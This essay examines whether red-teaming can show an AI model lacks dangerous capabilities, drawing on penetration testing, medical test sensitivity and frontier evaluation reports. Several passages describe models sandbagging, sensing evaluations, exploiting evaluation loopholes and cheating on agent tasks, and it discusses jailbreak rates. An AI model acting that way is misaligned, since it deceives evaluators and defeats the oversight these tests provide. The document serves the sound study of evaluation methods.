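# Can red-teaming show that an AI model lacks dangerous capabilities?

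## What red-teaming is and what it is asked to prove

In red-teaming, people or programs test a system by trying to make it fail or do harm. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large language model or an agent built on one, and the testers use hostile prompts, staged tasks and simulated targets. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models do this before release, as do government institutes and specialist firms. They want to find faults worth fixing and to learn whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon.

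When testers do not observe the dangerous capability, the outcome is a null result. A rule-out claim is the stronger claim that the model lacks the capability. How far a null result supports a rule-out claim depends on how good the test was, which is hard to establish.

### From war games to language models

The term "red-teaming" comes from American war games, in which a "blue team" played against an enemy "red team". The red team's job was to think as the enemy would and so expose weak points in operational plans (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*). The practice later spread to computer security, where people with offensive hacking skills imitate an attacker's methods to try to get into a particular network or building. A related practice is the penetration test, an authorised attack on a computer system, limited in scope and time,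 to find weaknesses an intruder could use.

"Red-teaming" took on a looser meaning when people began applying it to language models. A tester who breaks into a computer network and reads a file she should not have been able to reach has clearly succeeded, but it is less obvious what counts as breaking a language model. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, acknowledged that AI red-teaming had no agreed best practices. Many people use the term for getting a model to produce output that its developer has forbidden, while others use it for the separate task of measuring what the model can do.

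The prompts that testers choose in advance also limit which harms they can find. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse collections of hostile prompts, and they argue that such collections define what counts as harm. A collection with no prompts about a particular harm will produce a null result for that harm, whichever model is tested.

A dangerous-capability evaluation has a narrower purpose than red-teaming in general. It tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates safety evaluations from commercial ones, which mostly track performance. The evaluator starts from a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps and with what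 resources. Evaluators can't let a model help build a real weapon as a test, so they usually substitute a proxy task, a safer or cheaper one that should require the same abilities.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the methods of the British government's AI institute after its first year of work. Automated question sets come first, because they are quick and cover many topics. Agent tasks go further by giving the model tools and asking it, for instance, to find a hidden piece of text in a target computer. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time with the model, either working through the steps of a fixed scenario or pursuing a broad goal to see how far the model gets. Human studies measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other resources, such as an internet search. These studies use harmless stand-ins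 for the harmful tasks. Expert red-teaming examines a scenario in the most depth, but it is expensive, and the institute noted that its testers usually tried each scenario only once.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A report that a model "passed red-teaming" may be about the model's capability, its propensity or its safeguards. Capability is whether the model can do the harmful thing, and propensity is whether it tends to do harmful things unprompted. Safeguards are the protections meant to keep people from using the model to cause harm, and the question is whether users can get past them. An input that gets past them is called a jailbreak.

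A public scoreboard shows how easily the first and last of these are confused. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists safety results for dozens of models. Its chemical and biological benchmarks report the "chance of a break within one attempt", where an attempt is a jailbreak attack seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, scored 1.4% for chemistry and 2.9% for biology. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released at about the same time, scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

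The benchmark behind the 1.4% figure counts how often an attack gets through, so reliable refusal keeps the figure low however much GPT-6.2 Astra knows. The figure therefore doesn't show that the model would be nearly useless to a would-be poisoner. OpenAI rates it "High" for biological and chemical capability, the level at which the company requires special protections, according to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A small model with no protections and a poor grasp of chemistry could do much worse on the same benchmark and be much less dangerous.

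In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, compared several versions of the model that shared one checkpoint (the saved state of a trained model) and differed only in their safeguards. On a multi-step task in a hazardous area of biology, the version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, while all three versions with full production safeguards refused every request. A tester with access only to those three would have recorded no successes. That would have been an excellent result for the safeguards, but no evidence that the model lacked the capability.

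In another version, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for biological danger, but left the model able to refuse on its own. It refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them with the classifiers still off. Safeguards can change that much within weeks, in either direction, while the model's underlying ability stays the same. This is a good reason to adopt CSET's 2025 suggestion that testers of a model's guardrails should also have an unguarded version for comparison.

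The same split appeared with an earlier model. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 combinations of publicly documented attacks against each of four leading models, looking for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found none on GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats that model as High capability in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry.

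Even as a measure of safeguards, a one-attempt rate can mislead, because attackers can try as often as they like. In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about one in four, succeeded at least once. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards also weaken under sustained pressure, based on the tracker's data.

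Measuring propensity requires a different kind of test, in which nobody asks for the bad behaviour. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which they cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The low figure is welcome, but it is not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would be bad at cheating. Propensity can also make a capability test unreliable, because a model may deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. Sandbagging is easier when the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

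### What a negative test is worth

Doctors have long dealt with this problem and have useful terms for it. In an invented example, a clinic swabs the throats of 100 people known to have a bacterial infection, and 90 test positive. The test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects an infection that is present, is 90%. The clinic then swabs 100 people known not to have the infection, and 95 test negative. The test's specificity, the chance that it comes back negative when there is no infection, is 95%. Together, these two figures describe the test's diagnostic validity, or how well it separates people who have the infection from those who don't.

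A patient who tests negative should first ask about the test's sensitivity. A negative result is reassuring if the test catches nearly every infection, but the patient learns little from it if the test misses half of them. Sensitivity also depends on technique, because a nurse who barely touches the tonsils will get negatives from very sick people. The clinic knows the swab's sensitivity only because it once tried the swab on people whose infection it had confirmed by other means.

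The same ideas apply to AI models. Diagnostic validity becomes a test's ability to separate models that have a capability from models that lack it. Good swabbing corresponds to elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing budget or further training. The confirmed patient corresponds to a positive control, a model known to have the capability, which testers use to measure how often their test detects it. A Frontier Model Forum report on capability assessments similarly calls for evaluations that accurately measure the capabilities they claim to assess, which requires proper elicitation, controls and baselines. By this standard, SecureBio's task had no sensitivity to capability when run on the production versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, because every trial came back negative even though the ability was present in the checkpoint.

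Success is therefore stronger evidence than failure, because one genuine success shows that a model can do a task, while a failure may be due to the model or to the tester. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) summarises cybersecurity results of both kinds for GPT-6.2 Astra. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including a popular mobile operating system. In the same evaluation, no model got into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. Those challenges may be beyond the model, or it may have needed more time, better tools or a differently worded task, or it may have done less than it could. The number of failures alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

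Red-teamers can also miss a capability by chance. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts. A tester who tried only once would have had close to an even chance of seeing the model fail at a kind of task it can do.

UK AISI's evaluators tried different prompts, extra training and scaffolding (software around the model that lets it use tools or query itself repeatedly), but judged that they were still far from being able to claim they had come close to the performance a well-motivated attacker might get from a model. They also found that a model's performance varied greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a low score in one area was no basis for judging the others.

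Successes can also mislead, so specificity matters. A model may have seen the test questions in training, or the grader may accept an answer that would not work in practice. The British evaluators pointed out that using the same tasks for elicitation and the final test leads to overestimates, so they keep the two sets separate. Testers can usually check a suspicious success by repeating it or trying it on a new target, but a suspicious failure is harder to check.

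According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, so its results are a snapshot under particular conditions. This is right about proof, but it leaves open how much evidence red-teaming provides when it finds nothing. The comparison with medicine is more encouraging, since doctors can routinely rule out illnesses on negative tests because they know how often those tests miss.

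### Where null results carry weight

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which itself evaluates AI models. The policies commit developers to testing whether their models are approaching capability thresholds, such as the ability to assist with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to adding protections when a model reaches one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it then needs adequate safeguards before deployment. It reaches Critical if it could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm. In cybersecurity, one of the criteria for Critical is that the model can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level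 goal.

When red-teaming finds no evidence that a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer can avoid considerable cost and delay, so it has an interest in getting that result. The result may also be used as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases into its release process and that it evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage of development.

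Governments are the other main users of red-teaming. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the American and British AI institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, among one developer's outside testers, whose remit covers both capabilities and safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for an earlier Astra model in August 2026, it said it would ask government agencies to evaluate the model before deployment. In its account of its first year, the British institute said the science was too young for independent tests to certify that a system is safe.

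Testers also have little time. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, gave preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The most thorough tier of testing in the British institute's scheme includes full expert red-teaming and sometimes human studies, and can take several weeks on its own.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest assessment of how reliable such testing is, drawing on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It concludes that pre-deployment safety testing as a whole, including red-teaming, has become harder to do reliably. Models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected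 before deployment. The report also notes that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The first of these problems has got worse since February 2026, at least at one developer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model's biology results are also hard to reconcile. Its scores on OpenAI's own high-level tests fell slightly, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and Sequitur Research, another outside evaluator, found large improvements. thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model sensed it was being tested and was in effect sandbagging. That may be right, but three sets of testers using different tasks could also disagree this much about a model that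 was doing its best throughout, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which happened.

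## What penetration testing can show about a computer system

Owners of computer systems have long paid people to try to break in, a practice called penetration testing. When the testers fail, the owners have to decide what that shows about the system's security, a problem they faced decades before AI developers did. A penetration test is easier to interpret than a test of a language model because its target is simpler, a known set of machines with rules about who may use them.

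### A penetration test from start to finish

A hospital might hire a security firm to run a penetration test to find out whether an outsider could reach its patient records. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides such a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

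During planning, before any testing begins, the hospital and the firm agree on a goal and a scope. The scope might include the public website and the appointment system but exclude the machines that run the wards. They also write rules of engagement covering what the testers may do, at what hours, and when they must stop. The hospital's management then approves the plan in writing, because the testers need the owner's consent. The testers should also check that every network address on their list belongs to the hospital.

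These choices affect what the test can find. The testers may start outside, with little more than a list of addresses, or inside, with an ordinary employee's account. If the hospital wants both, the outside test usually comes first, so that the testers don't carry inside knowledge into it. The hospital can also keep the test secret from its technical staff to see how they respond. Secrecy makes the test more realistic but slower and more expensive. Testers in a secret test normally get in through the most basic flaws and leave many others unfound.

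Discovery begins with reconnaissance, in which the testers collect public information about the hospital, check which machines respond, and work out what software those machines run. They then compare that software with databases of known vulnerabilities. Automated scanners do this quickly but raise many false alarms. A person is much slower but may notice a new or obscure flaw that a scanner would miss.

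In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit the flaws they suspect. A successful attack confirms the flaw but often gives only partial access. The testers then return to discovery to look for the next weakness from their new position, and continue until they reach the records or run out of ideas or time. They can also stop just before a step that would cause damage.

The testers keep logs throughout, then write a report that lists the vulnerabilities, rates the risks and recommends fixes. Suppose this report describes a single route to the patient records and a dozen attempts that failed. The hospital can be sure that the route existed on the day of the test, because the testers used it. It can also believe that these testers found no other route within the scope and time they had.

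A penetration test can't show that the testers found every route into a system. Scarfone and colleagues point out that time limits usually make a test narrow, while a real attacker can take as long as he needs and use methods that testers avoid because they might crash the system. If the testers work on a copy to protect the real system, differences between the two can hide flaws. A firewall can also hide a weakness by blocking some of the testers' traffic. The result describes the system only as it was during the test, and the next software update may change the system.

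If the testers were good and had two weeks, their failure still means that an attacker of similar skill, with the same starting point and the same amount of time, would probably have failed too. That may be all the hospital needs if it mostly fears opportunistic criminals, but it is much less reassuring if the likely attacker is a foreign intelligence service.

### Why a failed attack does not prove security

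The best-known statement of this limit comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who argued around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. His reason was that programs usually have too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that takes one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer that checks a billion a second can test them all in under five seconds. If the function takes two such numbers, the same computer needs about 585 years. Most programs accept far more varied input, so testers can try only a tiny sample.

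The first of those two functions is an exception to Dijkstra's rule, because someone can test every case. Security testers sometimes do this too. In a brute-force password check, an assessor's software generates every possible password up to a certain length and compares each with the stored record. If the software works correctly and finds no match, this null result rules out every password in that set. The result is conclusive only because the set was small enough to search completely.

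Formal proof is the other exception. Mathematicians prove that a program meets a written specification for every input, rather than testing it on examples. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, which had under 10,000 lines of code. The proof assumed that the hardware worked as described, so it couldn't rule out attacks that exploit hardware flaws. Nine years later researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of such flaws in modern processors that lets one program read another's private data.

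Interest in proofs of this sort grew partly out of the work of "tiger teams", groups that the US military and its contractors assigned to break into shared computers in the early 1970s. The teams usually succeeded. Even Multics, an operating system designed with security as a goal from the start, had serious holes when Paul Karger and Roger Schell evaluated it for the US Air Force in 1974. Owners repaired the holes one team found, and the next team found others. Critics called this "penetrate and patch" and wanted designers to put the security-critical functions into a core small enough to check completely.

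The criticism is right about assurance. If nobody knows how many flaws a system has, repairing ten of them reveals little about how many remain. But penetrate and patch can still improve a system's security for years without showing that the system is secure. Each repair closes a route that an attacker could have used, and if testers find the easy flaws first, the remaining ones will take more skill to find. Frequent software updates weaken this benefit because they introduce new flaws that are easy to find.

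Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, applied Dijkstra's point to security, arguing that no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure, though one break-in shows that a system is insecure. A year with no detected break-ins could mean that the defences held, that nobody tried, or that somebody got in unnoticed.

Herley then argued that evidence can refute a claim that a security measure is sufficient, but not a claim that one is necessary. If an expert says a firewall is sufficient to protect the hospital, a break-in through the firewall proves her wrong. If she says monthly password changes are necessary, refuting her would require finding a hospital that was secure without them, and no observation can establish that any hospital is secure. A useless precaution can therefore stay on the list of requirements indefinitely.

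Evidence can refute a claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability, so the claim gains some credibility each time skilled people try to refute it and fail. Herley's argument is a bigger problem for claims of the form "no model is safe unless its developer has run this test".

His conclusion is about arbitrary systems, so the password search and the seL4 proof don't contradict it. Both avoid the problem by replacing "secure" with a narrower property stated in advance, such as "the password is not among these", but the owner may care about something that property leaves out.

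### How much testers miss

None of these arguments gives a miss rate, but one way to roughly estimate it is to have several people examine the same system. Anne Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No reviewer found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably more effective. The reviewers read code rather than attacking a live system, so this is only indirect evidence about penetration testers. It is still a reason not to assume that when one person finds nothing, any other competent person would also have found nothing.

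Comparing testers' findings can also help estimate what they all missed. Suppose one team finds ten flaws and a second team, working independently, finds eight, including four of the first team's ten. The second team therefore seems to catch about 40% of the flaws, so its eight would suggest a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 14, which leaves roughly six undiscovered. This method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are so subtle that both teams tend to miss them, the number left is higher.

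Another way is to track privately known flaws and see how long they stay hidden from the public. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw with no public fix, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017) did this kind of tracking in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They used a rare private dataset of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, and more than half of these were still publicly unknown.

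Exploits and the flaws behind them had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after initial discovery. About a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile within a year. Ablon and Bogart looked for features that would predict a long or short life and found none. An owner therefore can't assume that the flaws still hidden in her system are of a recognisable type that she could look for separately.

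These figures show that exploitable flaws can go unreported for years, but they don't measure how often penetration tests miss flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the dataset is small and possibly unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry most about rivals who find a flaw and keep quiet. Someone else may have found a flaw long before its recorded life ended. The sample consists of flaws that skilled people had found and turned into working attacks, and these flaws may be harder to find than most. The data are also ten years old. Irregular's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that AI models can now find previously unknown flaws, so hidden flaws may not last as long as they did.

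Marcel Böhme tried to use a test's own results to estimate the risk that remains after it. He studied fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a piece of software and checks for failures. His *STADS* (2018) treats this like the ecologist's problem of estimating how many species are still undiscovered. If a biologist has caught 1,000 beetles and many of the species have turned up only once, she should expect to find more new ones. If she has seen every species dozens of times, she has probably found nearly all that her traps can catch.

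The Good–Turing estimator expresses this as a formula:

U ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs tried, f₁ is the number of "species" seen exactly once, and U is the chance that the next input will reveal a new species. In fuzzing, a species can be a path, which is the sequence of steps the software takes in response to an input. If a million inputs have produced 50 paths that appeared only once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000.

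When the fuzzer has found no errors, U is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains. An error would itself be a new species, so finding one can't be more likely than finding any new species. In one of Böhme's fuzzing runs, the discovery probability had fallen to about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. He takes this as a partial answer to Dijkstra, because testing can show that bugs are absent with a certain likelihood, which rises as the run goes on.

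The answer is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the probability applies to a single input, and fuzzers are fast. At 5,000 inputs a second, a fuzzer would run 50 million in under three hours, and at 2 in 100 million it would find about one new path on average in that time, though most new paths are harmless. Second, and more seriously, the estimate depends on how the fuzzer generates its inputs. An input that the fuzzer would produce once in a trillion tries could be the first thing a clever attacker thinks of. From Böhme's number, the owner can judge what more of the same fuzzing would probably find, but an attacker may find something very different.

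Testers can also measure directly how sensitive their tests are by planting flaws. In mutation testing, they make many small changes to a program and count how many their tests detect. The planted errors serve as positive controls, but they are less informative if they don't resemble real errors, which are often harder to spot because nobody meant to make them.

### What changes when the target is an AI model

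A penetration test is useful mainly for the flaws it finds. The hospital can fix them, and the security firm can check the fixes. Even a test that misses half the flaws is worth paying for. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer often hopes the testers will find nothing. It therefore relies most on a null result, which computer security experts have learned to trust less than any other finding.

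A flaw in the hospital's software is a mistake, and a programmer can usually correct it without removing anything the staff need. A model's ability to write an attack program isn't a mistake that can be patched, because it comes from the same programming skill that customers pay for. Developers mostly leave the ability in place and put safeguards around it, so a second test measures the safeguards.

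Even ordinary weaknesses in AI systems can be hard to fix. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) cite adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make an image classifier go wrong. Researchers have studied them for over a decade and made little progress. Sinha and colleagues add that computer security also has unpatchable flaws, such as Spectre and the insecure protocol that directs internet traffic. Security teams deal with these by blocking known attacks, making others harder to carry out, and adding layers of defence. This is good advice for safeguards, but it helps less with a capability, where the worry is that the model does a task well.

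The hospital also has rules about who may read a patient's file, so everyone can agree on whether a break-in has occurred. A general-purpose model has no comparable specification of everything it can and can't do, so its developer has to find out by trying. Evaluators must decide for themselves which tasks count as a dangerous capability and how well the model has to do them. Two teams that make different choices can reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

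The lack of a specification also removes both exceptions to Dijkstra's rule. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "helps someone make a weapon" to base a proof on. Exhaustive search is also infeasible, because a model with a vocabulary of, say, 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments it reads) has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts that are just ten tokens long.

Penetration testers can partly make up for these limits by inspecting the system. Scarfone and colleagues recommend combining attacks with reviews of documents, settings and logs, because a review can reveal weaknesses that an attack would miss. Because people wrote the software, other people can usually read it. Researchers can't yet read a language model in the same way, since they only partly understand how its internal workings produce its answers. When an evaluation finds no dangerous capabilities, they therefore have much less independent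 evidence to check that result against.

Repetition also matters more when testing a language model. An attack that works on the hospital's website on Monday will often work again on Tuesday if nobody has changed the software, though there are exceptions, such as flaws that depend on split-second timing. A language model's results normally vary, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did on OpenAI's browser-flaw test. Sinha and colleagues recommend randomised tests and varied conditions to deal with this. To interpret a null result, readers need the report to say how many times the testers tried each task.

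The tester's skill also plays a different role in penetration tests than in capability evaluations. In a penetration test, the testers work against the system, and a weak team misses flaws that exist whether or not anyone looks for them. In a capability evaluation, the testers work with the model to elicit its abilities, so the score depends on their skill as well as on the model, even though the claim that the model lacks a capability is about the model alone.

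Models have some advantages over a hospital's computer system as test subjects, because a saved checkpoint doesn't change. Evaluators can copy it, run the same task thousands of times and return to the identical model a year later with better methods. But IEEE Spectrum quotes Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red-teaming, as saying that if the system under test "isn't sufficiently static", then "we're just chasing the past". That is a fair complaint about AI products, which developers update often. The evaluators' result applies to the checkpoint they tested, so a developer who releases a later one needs some reason to think the result carries over.

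### The debate over whether AI red-teaming belongs to cybersecurity

These differences have led to a disagreement about who should do this work and by what rules. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) listed the relation between AI and conventional red-teaming as an open question. A year later, several of the same researchers argued in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming and that the two should merge.

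Their main argument is that real attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI. A chatbot or an agent consists of a model inside many layers of ordinary software, and components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. A team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, therefore doesn't imitate a real attacker. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly criticizes the field for concentrating on flaws in individual models, and recommends testing the whole system throughout its development as well as the model itself.

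Sinha and colleagues support their case with a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the test or a systematic scan for weaknesses. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Research papers may leave out routine planning, so the two fields could differ less in practice than in their papers. Sinha and colleagues also describe a failure caused by weak coordination. Outside researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told the company, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Computer security has established procedures for disclosing a flaw to everyone it affects, which might have prevented this.

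In *AI Red Teaming*, the American cybersecurity agency CISA similarly treats red-teaming as part of the testing and validation methods that software engineers have used for more than four decades, and urges AI evaluators not to reinvent them.

CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* treats prompt attacks and traditional cyber red-teaming as separate kinds of test. They need different expertise and test environments, and neither can replace the other because they assess different things. Another CSET article reports some experts' view that attacking a model with prompts is more like stress-testing software than breaking into a network. Others who want to keep the fields apart have proposed separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. They worry that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

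Sinha and colleagues have the stronger argument about products. An agent that reads a company's email and runs programs on its computers needs testers who understand both models and networks, and AI testers would benefit from written rules of engagement and explicit threat models. They also cite the criticism that many jailbreak studies do not examine whether an attacker could have found the same information with a web search. The same objection would apply to a cyber red team that worked on a difficult way into a system and ignored an easy one.

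The weakest-link argument from Sinha and colleagues doesn't extend to capability, though. It explains how to protect a system from attackers, while a capability evaluation measures what the model could do for them. Securing every layer of software around a model would not change its knowledge of virology, and Sinha and colleagues themselves advise security teams to bring in virologists and chemists when weapons are the concern. CSET is right on this point that one test can't replace the other. A developer still needs both, because a thief who breaks into its network and copies the model gets its full capability and can run it without the safeguards.

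## Stating the claim: threat models, proxy tasks and comparison groups

Before they test a model, evaluators write down the threat model in enough detail that everyone can tell which results would prove a safety claim false. Otherwise, no test can refute a developer's claim that its new model "is not dangerous". If testers get the model to help with a break-in, the developer can reply that the claim was about biological weapons, attacks by amateurs, or attacks that do serious damage.

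### From "not dangerous" to a claim that can fail

Suppose the developer tries again with "the model doesn't help amateurs attack hospitals". This names an actor and a harm, but it leaves out how much time and money the amateurs have, how often they would need to succeed, and what they could have done without the model. A version that fills these gaps might read:

> People with no security training who have two weeks, $500 of computing and the model with its safeguards off will reach the patient records of a small hospital network at most five percentage points more often than similar people with the same time and money, a search engine and free hacking tools.

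If 30% of the people with the model reach the records and 10% of those without it do, the claim is false. A test with few participants could still be inconclusive, but nobody can dispute afterwards what it was meant to test.

Changing any part of the claim can change the answer. Experienced intruders might gain more from the model than amateurs do, or they might gain less because they already know the information it would provide. Even at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who can easily try 1,000 hospitals should expect to get into about ten. The words "with its safeguards off" make this a claim about capability, so a claim about the released product would need a separate test.

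The comparison group is the part that evaluators most easily leave out. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance with the model) / (performance without it)

If the model raises the success rate from 20% to 22%, U is 1.1. If it raises the rate from 0.1% to 2.1%, U is 21, although the difference is two percentage points in both cases. The difference is more useful for estimating how many extra attacks would succeed, while the ratio shows more clearly that people who could do almost nothing before now have a chance. The two measures can rank results differently, so anyone making the claim has to state which one they are using. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. In a small study, an infinite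 ratio can occur by chance, for instance if one of 20 people succeeds with the model and none of 20 succeeds without it.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example of a threat model with stated limits. The adversary has a general scientific education but no expertise in the field, can question a commercial model without limit, and has no laboratory. The threat model excludes AI agents that work alone for long periods and any harm that occurs after the model answers. Because the adversary can't make a weapon without a laboratory, the results can only cover what the model would tell him.

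Even within those limits, they found no single ranking of danger. They tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, measuring each model's knowledge, how well its refusals withstood repeated attempts to bypass them, and how usable its answers were when it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well their refusals held, and the models with the most robust refusals gave answers that were no less usable when they complied. Which of the 12 is most dangerous therefore depends on whether they are compared before or after their safeguards fail.

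### What has to be true for failure to count

A precise claim can still be impossible to support. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the assumptions an evaluator needs to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it failed a test. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In their procedure, evaluators list the routes by which a model could cause harm, design a proxy task for each route, and try to get the model to do it. If the model can't do the tasks, they conclude that it is probably safe to release. This works only if the list is complete, if a model that fails a proxy task would also fail the real one, and if the evaluators gave the model the prompts, tools and computing budget it needed to perform at its best.

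The list of routes can be incomplete even when every test is sound. Evaluators might correctly find that the model can't help an amateur break into the hospital over the internet. But if they never check whether it can help him talk a receptionist into resetting a password, the claim about the hospital could still be false.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people, because evaluators only have to find the routes that malicious people would find. This is much harder when those people work for a well-resourced government. Barnett and Thiergart say it may also be substantially harder when the threat is an AI system acting on its own, since the system might notice routes that no human has thought of. They call it infeasible only for future systems of that kind.

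Failing a proxy task shows that a model can't do the real task only if anything that can do the real task can also do the proxy. For example, someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, so the pool is a good proxy for ruling people out. It is a poor proxy for identifying Channel swimmers, because most people who can swim a length couldn't swim the Channel. The best proxy for ruling a capability out is therefore an easy task that the real one clearly requires. A hard task that closely resembles the real one is best for showing that a model has the capability.

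A proxy task can't rule out a threat if someone could cause the harm without the skill it tests. For example, evaluators might test whether a model can write code that exploits a software flaw, on the theory that an intruder needs such code. A model that fails this test could still help an intruder find a leaked password. When the threat is misuse, the person using the model may also supply the skill that the proxy tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, add that a model that narrowly fails at every component of a task might still pick up what it lacks from material it reads while working.

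A model can also fail a proxy task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, and the model did not complete it. As AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains, the model got stuck on the ordinary computer network leading to the industrial part, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Within weeks a newer checkpoint of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

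In their second paper, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. They make an exception in principle for misuse. If evaluators are better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model, attackers can't get anything from it that the evaluators couldn't. Evaluators can have advantages such as access to versions of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. They lose those advantages if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it.

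This exception matters more than the general rule, at least for misuse, and it is the best reason to name the actor. Nobody can put a limit on everything a model might ever do, but the hospital claim only requires a limit on what untrained people could get out of the model in two weeks. A skilled team with better access can reasonably hope to get more out of it than those people would. The same team would have little basis for a claim about a foreign intelligence service.

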